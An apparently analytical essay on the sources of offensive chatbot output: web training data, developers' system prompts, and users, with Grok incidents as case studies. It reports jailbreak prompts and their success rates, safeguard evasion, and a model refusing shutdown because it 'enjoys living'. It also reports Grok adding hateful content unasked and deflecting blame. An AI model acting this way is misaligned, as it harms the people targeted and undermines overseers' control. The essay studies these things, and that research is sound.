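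Developers seldom use Common Crawl unfiltered. A common method is to train a small language model on Wikipedia and discard pages that it predicts badly, on the theory that they are poorly written. Luccioni and Viviano found that this works well for filtering out pornography. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 2.0% of the worst third of their sample by this measure and 0.08% of the best third. But hateful text can be well written, and one of the hate detectors flagged 5.7% of the worst third and 5.8% of the best.

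More recent audits suggest that openly hateful pages are rarer than this. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a million pages each from Common Crawl and two collections filtered from it, C4 and FineWeb. Unlike the older detectors, GPT-4o had instructions to separate pages that promote something harmful from pages that merely discuss it. In all three collections, 0.2% to 0.3% of pages promoted hate or violence, while 1.2% to 3.5% discussed it. Harmful pages of all kinds, including pornography and advice on self-harm, made up 2.1% to 4.1%.

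Most of the gap between 0.2% and 4% or more probably comes from this difference in definition. GPT-4o also missed some pages, finding only 61% of those that promoted hate or violence in a test set labelled by human experts. But the newer audit's findings on filtering match the older one's. C4 had far less harmful sexual content than Common Crawl (0.5% of pages, compared with 2.2%), but its share of hateful pages was no smaller.

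Even 0.2% of the training data is a lot of text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that a large version of the open model OLMo 2 was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. If 0.2% of that were hateful, the training data would include about nine billion tokens of hateful text.

Audits that rely on samples can miss rare clusters of bad pages. To avoid this, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a searchable index of all the German, French, Italian and Swiss German pages in a filtered collection meant for a Swiss language model. They searched it for slurs and abusive expressions, and a typical term in German, French or Italian still appeared on thousands of pages. Many of these pages were harmless. For example, the top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your face" included a site that collects sayings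 and a shop selling a mug printed with the phrase.

Most audits cover English, but web text in other languages can be worse. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study of a multilingual Common Crawl collection in which pornography exceeded 10% of the content for 11 languages. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. They found what they call pollution in many of the corpora, in widely varying amounts. The polluted content in the snapshots also changed over time, so a filter made for one year's web pages may work badly on the next year's.

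### Critics of indiscriminate scraping

A defender of scraping might reply that the web reflects society, and that a model trained on it is no worse than the rest of us. Bender and colleagues deny that the web is representative. They argue that scraped text contains more white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views than the population holds, because each step in collecting it favours some people over others:

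- **Writing.** Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. GPT-2's corpus came from links on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.
- **Staying.** Harassment drives some groups off large platforms. The authors cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent them stayed up.
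- **Crawling.** Programs that follow links are less likely to find small sites with few links to them, such as the blogs where some older people write about age discrimination.
- **Filtering.** C4's makers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words". Most of the words concern sex, and some are words that gay people use about themselves, so the filter removes friendly discussion along with pornography.

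This is good evidence that scraped text leaves people out, but weaker evidence that it exaggerates hateful opinions. The second claim is based on who writes online, with no comparison between the share of hateful text and the share of people who hold such views. We can't tell how many Reddit users are white supremacists just from knowing that most are young men.

Bender and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop, in which people post a model's abusive output online and developers scrape it to train the next model. They recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document, which would mean much smaller collections. OLMo 2's training data contains about 3.2 billion documents, and a person glancing at one per second would need a century to get through them.

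Other critics think the problem grows with the size of the collection. Birhane (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared two collections of web images and their captions, one with 400 million pairs and the other with two billion. The captions in the larger collection contained nearly 12% more hateful content. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports the same pattern for hateful, targeted and aggressive captions at every threshold score the researchers used.

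Two collections are too few to establish a general law, and chatbots learn mostly from web pages rather than captions. Both collections came from Common Crawl, and the second paper's authors suspect that the larger one had a higher proportion of hate because it drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl, not because of its size as such. If so, a developer who chose the sources of additional pages carefully could collect more text without raising the proportion of hate.

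### Tracing a reply to its sources

Audits describe a whole corpus. To find out which documents lie behind a particular reply, researchers have two main kinds of tool.

Some tools look for training text that matches a reply. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an OLMo model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each, typically within five seconds. In one example, it matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" from an OLMo model's Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

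If a chatbot produced a long racist paragraph and the tool found the same paragraph in a scraped forum, we could be fairly confident that the model had memorised it. A short match may be a coincidence, because many people write the same common phrases. A model can also learn to express contempt for a group from thousands of posts without copying a sentence from any of them, and the tool would then find no match. The developers warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the reply. The tool also needs the full training data, so outsiders can't use it on chatbots whose makers keep that data private.

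The other kind of tool estimates causes directly. An influence function approximates how much less probable a reply r would have been if the developers had left document d out of the training data and trained the model again. Retraining a large model once for each document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers use a formula instead:

influence of d on r ≈ ∇L(r)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here L is the penalty from pretraining. The term ∇L(d) measures how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty on the document, and ∇L(r) does the same for the reply. H⁻¹ adjusts for training moving some combinations of weights more easily than others. A high score means the weight changes that helped the model predict the document also made the reply more likely.

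*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent, and the assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living. For a small model, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as one about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in the desert.

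This supports the idea that chatbots take some of their stranger lines from fiction about machines. It also suggests that we should seldom expect to trace a reply to a single page, because the influence on typical replies was spread over a great many passages. But the team could search only a fraction of the training data. They also calculated influence on models that had finished only pretraining, while the assistant that wrote the reply had received further training.

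Other researchers doubt that influence functions work at all on large models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because they measure changes in a model's weights, and those changes may not affect its behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes instead comparing the model's internal activity for a harmful reply with its activity for training examples. This method tries to identify the responsible phrases as well as the documents.

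Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences in cases where the models needed them. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind. For another, involving words like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, it was at most 35%. For a question about the capital of France, for example, most of the top sentences might mention Paris but not France.

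According to the paper, influence functions find relevant text on average but could lead people to blame the wrong documents. The experiments used models that were tiny by current standards and did not test offensive text. Still, because the method has trouble finding the source of a simple fact, its results are weak evidence about the source of a slur.

### Whether a given reply came from hateful pages

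Critics of the training-data view can accept these audits and still object that hateful pages in a corpus don't show that a given reply came from them. Nearly all web training data contains some hateful text, so its presence alone can't explain why one chatbot abuses people and another doesn't. Luccioni and Viviano themselves note that a model might combine several innocuous sentences into an offensive one. For example, it could learn the names of nationalities from the news and the word "disgusting" from restaurant reviews.

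Sindlinger and colleagues removed from a model's Wikipedia training data the sentences that linked the two parts of each fact it had learned, such as a country and its capital. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, perhaps because the model could use related facts or guess common names. This makes it more plausible that models could also produce insults without being trained on text that contains them.

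Supporters of the view can respond that they don't need to name a specific document. Medical researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing rates of the disease, without tracing any case to a particular cigarette. The experiment with two copies of GPT-2 is a similar comparison. Its main weakness is that both copies had already trained on GPT-2's original corpus. Researchers have since run a more direct test by varying the share of toxic text from the start of pretraining.

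The strength of the objection also depends on what the reply contains. An insult made of common words could come from almost any source, but a model is very unlikely to invent a slur. If a chatbot uses a slur that isn't in its context, the word was almost certainly in its training data.

A chatbot that uses a slur may not have learned it from a hateful page. In the collections Mendu and colleagues examined, six to twelve times as many pages discussed hate or violence as promoted it. A model can learn a slur, and whom people use it against, from a news report about someone who shouted it. The evidence that chatbots get offensive language from web text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get it from hateful web text. Even if a developer removed every hateful page, the model would probably still learn the words.

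## The view that developers' instructions and safeguards decide what comes out

Nearly every large language model has probably learned the common slurs, and every popular chatbot attracts people who try to make it use them. On the third view, web text and users therefore can't explain why one chatbot abuses people more often than another, or why a previously tolerable chatbot suddenly praises Hitler. The view attributes these differences to system prompts, later training, filters and decisions about where a chatbot may post, all of which vary between companies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) sums up the view in its subtitle, which calls language models "reflections of the people who program them," whereas Sejnowski thought they reflected the user.

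The comparison between chatbots has a weakness, because companies don't have the same users or training text. Grok answers people in public on X, where an outrageous reply can win attention, while most chatbots answer one person in private. Developers also filter web pages differently. A supporter could respond that developers choose the audience and the pages too, but that would make the view true by definition. The version worth testing is the narrower claim that, given the same model and users, instructions and safeguards decide whether offensive material comes out.

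Sudden changes in a single chatbot are a better test of this view. Retraining a model takes far longer than editing its system prompt, so if a chatbot changes overnight and changes back a day later, the web pages it trained on are an unlikely cause. The developer's instructions can change that quickly, but so can users' prompts, since a provocative one can go viral. To tell these two causes apart, we can look at the replies people got when they asked about something ordinary.

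A developer's instruction can also do much more damage than a single user's, because it enters the context of every conversation. Suppose a chatbot posts 50,000 replies a day and 1 in 100,000 is hateful, or one every two days. If a new line in the system prompt raises the rate to 1 in 500, the chatbot will post 100 hateful replies a day. Most users would still never get one, but the public would think the chatbot was out of control.

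### "White genocide" in May 2025

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok answered X users' questions about other topics by discussing the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. In an example from 404 Media, a baseball podcast had asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to the statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made it. The company admitted that this person had got around its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)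 records, and promised further checks. It restored the earlier prompt and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

This is the clearest case for the third view. The baseball podcast did not provoke Grok. The model's web training data presumably included the conspiracy theory, but that was also true the day before, when its answers about baseball did not mention it. The replies began after the change and stopped within hours.

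Many of Grok's replies would also have escaped a toxicity classifier. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes one that calls the claim "highly debated" and cites a group that reports high murder rates among white farmers. The reply contains no insults, but it was offensive because it presented a racist conspiracy theory as a reasonable position to someone who hadn't asked about it.

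xAI never disclosed exactly what the employee changed. Grok told users that its system prompt required it to accept the white genocide narrative "as real" and to work it into unrelated answers. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter. That is fair, though a system prompt is part of the context, so a model can copy from it. Its report of its instructions is therefore better evidence than its theories about why it wrote something, as long as nobody treats the report as a quotation.

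The same article describes a similar episode from February 2025, when an xAI engineer instructed Grok to disregard posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. Users were also the first to notice that change. In both cases xAI blamed an individual acting without permission. This may be true, but it shows only that the company did not intend the result. xAI, unlike its users, could have prevented an employee from editing the prompt.

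xAI also blamed the May change for a reply in which Grok doubted that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives." This is harder to assess. An order to give a certain answer about South Africa doesn't obviously lead to doubts about the Holocaust, and without the altered prompt, outsiders can't check whether it contained something broader.

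### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The next day, Musk told a user that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI was fixing this.

Two days later xAI apologised and gave a different account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around the model had accidentally brought back some old instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours. To find out which ones mattered, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. They blamed three:

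- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

A chatbot playing a polite assistant can usually answer a hateful post without copying its tone. The second instruction told Grok to copy the tone, while the first removed a reason to hold back and the third favored replies that kept people interested. xAI concluded that together the instructions led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

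According to both Musk and the company, Grok followed the lead of what users had written. The reinstated instructions can explain why the trouble started on the night of July 7, but the presence of provocative users can't, because X already had plenty of them. Musk's wording also partly supports the third view, because how readily a chatbot complies with its users depends on how the developer built it.

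Engadget reports that some of the antisemitic replies were unprompted. xAI's account suggests this could happen when someone asked an innocent question under a hateful post, because Grok was instructed to match the tone of the thread. The hateful content would then have come from other X users rather than the person asking.

xAI's account warrants caution. During a scandal, a company would much rather find the fault in three sentences it can quickly delete than in a model that was expensive to train. A few days before the outburst, Musk had also announced an update that would "significantly" improve Grok, so the old instructions may not have been the only recent change. And xAI said it had rebuilt the whole system as well as removing the instructions, so if Grok behaved better afterwards, outsiders can't tell which of these helped.

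### Whether another model would have done the same

xAI went further and blamed the system prompt instead of the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The ablations can't establish that. They changed the instructions and kept the model, so at most they show that Grok would not have written those replies without the instructions. Whether the model mattered is a question about what happens when the instructions stay and the model changes.

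For any model m, the effect of the three instructions on a particular thread is

effect(m) = P(hateful reply | thread, instructions, m) − P(hateful reply | thread, no instructions, m)

Suppose the instructions raised Grok's chance of a hateful reply from 0.1% to 5%. If they had a similar effect on other companies' models, xAI would be right that the model had little to do with it. But if they raised the chance only to 0.2% in those models, Grok's weights would have been as necessary as the instructions, and xAI's explanation would have left out one of the two causes.

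xAI's statement, as Engadget quotes it, mentions no trial of the instructions on another model. The experiment would be cheap, because the three instructions are public and anyone can put them in another model's system prompt above a hateful thread. A perfect repeat would also need the rest of the old prompt and the threads that Grok answered, but even a rough version would be more informative than the company's assurance.

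Other models might well react differently to the instructions, just as Llama and OLMo reacted differently to the same unfinished sentence. The three lines are also fairly mild. Many newspaper columnists write engagingly and are unafraid to offend the politically correct, but don't praise Hitler. None of the lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so the model must have drawn that material from the threads or from what it had learned.

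xAI's own later choices fit this reading. The Decoder reports that the revised system prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were "well substantiated". The company evidently did not think that an invitation to be politically incorrect was enough to cause the July posts. It also promised to correct another habit, in which Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion, "at the model level". So xAI accepts that some of Grok's unwanted behaviour comes from the model.

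Outsiders know little about how xAI trained that model. Musk has said he wants to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, with instructions for the people who label training data. They were to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. It would be a stretch to blame such guidelines for MechaHitler, but later training of this kind could affect how a model interprets an instruction not to fear giving offence.

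### Gibberish in August 2026

Chatbots can produce bizarre replies without a provocative user or bad training data. In August 2026 a user asked Grok to make a PDF and received several paragraphs of unconnected words, beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". The first reports came on August 19 and involved a version called Grok Lite, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). McKay's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) reports that another user asked for sources and got links to research on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI.

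An intermittent fault in the software that runs the model is a more likely cause of the gibberish than its training data, even though web pages do contain gibberish. A model that had learned to write like this from its training data would presumably have done it more widely, but Grok's account on X was unaffected and reporters at TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem. Starting again often fixed it, though some users got more nonsense after several attempts.

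A wrong sampling setting shows how such a fault could work. The model gives every candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a number called the temperature, T:

P(token) ∝ exp(z / T)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a sensible token scores 10 points more than an irrelevant one, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 10. Because the model has tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens to choose from, at the higher temperature it would pick one of them almost every time. The reply would be gibberish, even though the weights and the prompt were the same.

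Nobody outside xAI knows whether this is what happened. The American Bazaar attributes a statement about a "rare temporary generation glitch" to the company, but InternetUA reports that the statement came from the Grok account on X and that xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The chatbot probably could not explain this fault any more reliably than it could explain its earlier posts.

The episode supports the third view only for bizarre replies. Random words occasionally include a rude one, but they almost never form a coherent insult, let alone an argument for Nazism. Only a model that is working properly can produce a grammatical reply that demeans a particular group.

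### Whether a request excuses the reply

The three views differ most sharply on who is responsible for offensive outputs, and Grok's posts in March 2026 are an unusually good case for comparing them. Users on X had begun asking Grok for unrestrained "vulgar" posts. Elliott reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* that the replies included racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a football stadium crush that killed 97 of them, although a 2016 inquest had concluded that the fans were not responsible. Other posts mocked the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players.

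When people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok described it as a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter", which is the same as Littman's argument about the playwright.

The defence works better for some posts than for others. According to Gulf News' *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X*, one user asked for a vulgar post about Liverpool and told Grok to bring in Hillsborough. That user chose both the tone and the target. Another asked for something offensive about Manchester United supporters and told Grok to "really try to offend them". The request, as quoted, did not mention the Munich air crash. Grok added it, much as Copilot had added torture to a conversation about friendship. Even the first user had asked for a vulgar post, not necessarily a false account of how 97 people died.

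Grok also published its posts on a social network, where bereaved families could read them. A stranger who asked for banter could hardly consent on the families' behalf.

Timing strongly supported this view in 2025 but counts against it here. News reports trace the March posts to a trend among users and don't mention a new instruction from xAI. Users' behaviour had changed from a few weeks earlier, but Grok also differed from chatbots that would have refused the same requests. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* notes that many rivals are designed to be polite and cautious, while Musk has repeatedly boasted of Grok's lack of propriety. It also suggests that training data may have played a part, since a model pushed towards the rougher parts of the internet may reproduce their language. The explanations based on users, developers and training data are all true,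 and which one seems most important depends on what we compare the posts with.

A user's responsibility for offensive output doesn't have to reduce the developer's. If someone hires a writer to produce abuse, the person is fully to blame for ordering it and the writer is fully to blame for writing it. A chatbot can't be blamed as the writer can, which leaves the company that built it, gave it an account and advertised it as vulgar. After Tay in 2016 and Grok's own record in 2025, it is hard to believe that the company could not have foreseen the requests, and this weakens its case.

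X did not adopt Grok's defence. On March 9, 2026, Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs executive at the company, told a committee of British MPs that "there were some unacceptable responses". He said X had acted on the posts and its engineers were working to prevent a repeat, according to Carroll (2026), in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported the same day that some of the posts were still visible.

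### What regulators and courts have decided

The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and pointed to the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that makes online services responsible for dealing with illegal content. A government spokesperson said chatbots that let users share content fall under the Act and must prevent illegal material, including hatred. The company that provides the service has this duty even when a user asked for the material.

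But the duty concerns illegal content, and a sickening post can be legal. Grok's replies to critics stated that its Hillsborough post was not hate speech in UK law because football fans are not a protected group. This left out that prosecutors have pursued fans for chants mocking the disaster, as Elliott notes. Grok's definition of hate speech also included stirring up religious hatred, so it is a poor defence of the posts about Islam and Hinduism.

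The Act also covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces it, explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. The same insult could therefore be covered if Grok posted it on X and exempt if another chatbot wrote it in a private conversation. This distinction has some moral basis, since a public post can hurt people who never asked for it. But it fits badly with cases like Copilot's threats, where the person at risk was the user.

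Parliament has since moved to close the gap. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the House of Lords voted in March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred regulation. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, gave ministers the power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on how to use this power (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Companies covered would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports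 that a similar new law in Australia makes chatbot providers, among others, responsible for protecting users from seriously harmful material.

Ofcom has not yet ruled on Grok. It opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and it had not issued a provisional finding. The case page does not mention the March posts. Separately, X promised Ofcom in May that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met its speed targets but that Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled such content. That agreement covers posts on X whether a person or a chatbot wrote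 them.

xAI has meanwhile gone to court with the strongest legal version of blaming the user. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate sexual abuse images of children. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI says that he engineered prompts to defeat its safeguards. It also argues that its terms of service oblige him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), which objects that he used the tool in a way xAI had made possible.

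Even if xAI wins, the ruling may do little to establish who caused the images, because a contract can make one person pay another's costs regardless of who was at fault. The demand for repayment also matters only if the victims can make xAI pay. The claim appears to be undecided. In a separate case, women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of them, and a California federal judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Both disputes concern images, some of them plainly criminal, so neither would directly settle who is responsible for a racist joke.

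### The cost of refusing more

Developers have a serious objection to being held responsible for every offensive line that a user requests. It would lead them to make their chatbots refuse more, and some of those refusals would affect satirists, novelists and people who study hate speech, whose requests can look just like a troll's.

The trade-off is worse when most requests are legitimate. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests for offensive jokes or dialogue, 9,500 have a good purpose and 500 come from people who want to abuse someone. A strict filter that stops 90% of the abusive requests and only 10% of the legitimate ones would block 450 abusive requests and 950 legitimate ones, or about two legitimate requests for each abusive one. Real filters may do worse, because toxicity classifiers often flag people who quote hate to rebut it.

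Lawmakers face the same problem when they write rules. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises a Minnesota law against apps that undress people in photographs as not narrowly tailored to its target. xAI has sued to block the law. Ofcom says it is unlikely to routinely seek court orders to block websites, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

Counting refusals gives equal weight to refusing an acceptable request and producing an offensive reply, but the two are often not equally bad. A novelist can reword a refused request or write the scene unaided, but a family that has read a joke about a dead relative has already been hurt. The right balance depends on who will see the reply, which a developer knows before anyone uses the chatbot.

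A developer also doesn't have to choose between refusing a request and granting all of it. Grok could have written crude jokes about Manchester United's defending and left out the air crash. It could also have given the user a draft in private instead of publishing it from its own account, and satirists and researchers would still have had everything they asked for. The reply is therefore a good argument against making every chatbot refuse every offensive request, but a weak defence of the March posts.

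## Whether chatbots give offensive replies to harmless prompts

A harmless prompt neither contains offensive material nor asks for any. Chatbots' replies to such prompts could help decide between the three views, because each implies a different result. If users are mainly responsible, chatbots should almost never reply offensively to harmless prompts. If web text is mainly responsible, every model trained on it should occasionally do so. If developers' choices matter most, some chatbots should do so far more often than others, even with the same prompts.

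Gehman and colleagues tested base models rather than finished chatbots, and many of their prompts were halves of toxic sentences, so their results can't show whether chatbots give offensive replies to harmless prompts. Researchers have since scored the offensiveness of both user and chatbot messages in real conversations, and have tested chatbots on prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless.

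### Matching the user's tone

When someone shares a chat, the chatbot's company publishes it at a public web address. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for these addresses and collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They scored both the users' messages and the chatbots' replies with OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify.

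The team then tested whether chatbots are more toxic when their users are. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, those of the chatbot's. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two averages, which is 1 if both rank the conversations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 on all five platforms, whichever classifier the team used.

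Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis predicts this correlation, and the test covers far more conversations than the handful he discussed. Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic replies. But averages don't show who was offensive first, so the correlation would look the same if the chatbot had insulted the user and the user had sworn back. The topic of a conversation can also raise both toxicity scores without either side being offensive, such as when someone pastes in a news report about a massacre and gets an accurate summary.

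OpenAI's tool also flagged at least one message as offensive in only 9.4% of the conversations, so the correlation largely reflects how the other 90% rank against one another. A chat about breast cancer may score slightly higher than one about spreadsheets for both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and this counts as mirroring. For ChatGPT, the Spearman correlation between Detoxify scores was 0.66, but the Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to extreme scores, was only 0.30.

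Finally, a correlation doesn't show whether the user or the chatbot is more toxic. If a chatbot always scored twice as high as its user, the correlation would be 1, even though the chatbot would be making every conversation more toxic. The table shows how often each classifier flagged each side.

| Platform | Users (OpenAI) | Chatbot (OpenAI) | Users (Detoxify) | Chatbot (Detoxify) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
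| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Grok | 4.0% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

OpenAI's tool flagged Grok's messages more than 1.5 times as often as its users' messages, which wouldn't happen if Grok merely reflected its users. However, Detoxify flagged the users' messages more often than Grok's. Chatbot messages are also about eight times as long as user messages on average, so a classifier has more text in which to find something to flag.

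Comparing chatbots with one another avoids some of these problems. Both classifiers flagged Grok's messages at least twice as often as ChatGPT's, but flagged Grok's users only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as ChatGPT's. The larger gap between the chatbots than between their users favours the view that developers' choices matter. Part of the difference may still come from other people's writing, because Grok can search X while it answers, and the Grok conversations cited posts on X more than three times as often as Wikipedia. The Grok conversations also cover a different period, beginning in December 2024.

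The published figures also give a rough estimate of how often a classifier flagged only the chatbot. OpenAI's tool flagged a user message in 6.8% of conversations, a chatbot message in 5.8%, and at least one of the two in 9.4%. It therefore flagged only the chatbot in 2.6% of conversations, or 45% of those in which it flagged the chatbot at all. The same calculation for Detoxify gives 30%.

These shares are larger than we would expect if users provoked nearly all offensive replies, but they probably overstate how often chatbots were offensive without provocation. Littman's request for a racist character's lines might contain no words that a classifier would flag, and some of the flagged replies will be false alarms. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out conversations in which the chatbot was offensive first and the user then responded offensively.

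People also choose which conversations to share publicly. Yan and colleagues think that people mostly share chats they consider appropriate or valuable, which would leave out many in which the user was abusive. People also have more reason to share a shocking insult they didn't provoke than one they asked for. Both tendencies would make chatbots look more to blame than they are. As Littman complained, some people share replies they worked hard to get without showing how they got them, but a shared link normally includes the whole conversation.

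### An earlier collection with different biases

*WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an older collection, avoids this selection because its users agreed to publication before they typed anything. In exchange, they got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The collection contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The models are long out of date, so the collection is mainly of historical interest.

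At least one of Detoxify and OpenAI's tool flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of chatbot messages. Both tools flagged only 3.73% of user messages and 2.50% of chatbot messages. Counting messages with one flag, rather than requiring two, therefore nearly triples the estimated share of toxic user messages. The team also counted any Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic, a low threshold that makes false alarms more likely.

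Most of these messages had nothing to do with racism or abuse. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual. It flagged 5.93% of messages in the collection for sexual content and 0.14% for hate. Someone who asks for an erotic story and gets one hasn't been insulted or surprised, so the overall rates are poor evidence of how often chatbots give offensive replies to people who didn't want them.

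The service required no account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of messages from the service's users, about twice the rate in ShareChat. The true rate for ordinary users in that period may lie between the two, but it could also fall outside that range.

The team also counted how often people used seven well-known jailbreaks. The DAN prompt appeared 2,337 times and got a flagged reply 16% of the time, while one called JailMommy did so 71% of the time. Multiplying each prompt's uses by its success rate gives about 5,100 flagged replies, or roughly 3% of all flagged chatbot messages. The full influence of jailbreaks was larger, because they stay in the context and can affect later replies, but copied jailbreaks probably still account for only a small part of the total. Most users who wanted such text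 seem to have asked for it in their own words.

WildChat's best evidence of developers' influence is a drop in how often the classifiers flagged chatbot messages. In April and May 2023, they flagged chatbot messages more often than user messages. The chatbot's rate then fell sharply and stayed below the users' rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on June 27. Users may have changed over the same weeks, but a sudden fall in the chatbot's rate relative to theirs is hard to explain without a change in the model.

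### Separating what the prompt contained from what the model added

Real conversations rarely show how a chatbot would have replied to a different prompt. Researchers can better judge whether chatbots give offensive replies to harmless prompts by choosing the prompts themselves and rating each prompt and its reply separately.

For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft had trained annotators write 1,250 short prompts covering hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, at levels from safe to highly harmful. The team sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with no system prompt and the content filters off. Human raters then scored the prompts and replies on the same four-point scale.

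Harmful replies followed 109 of the 854 harmful prompts (13%) and 32 of the 396 safe ones (8%). Harmful replies were therefore only about 1.6 times as likely after a harmful prompt as after a safe one. If prompts were the main cause, we would expect a much larger difference.

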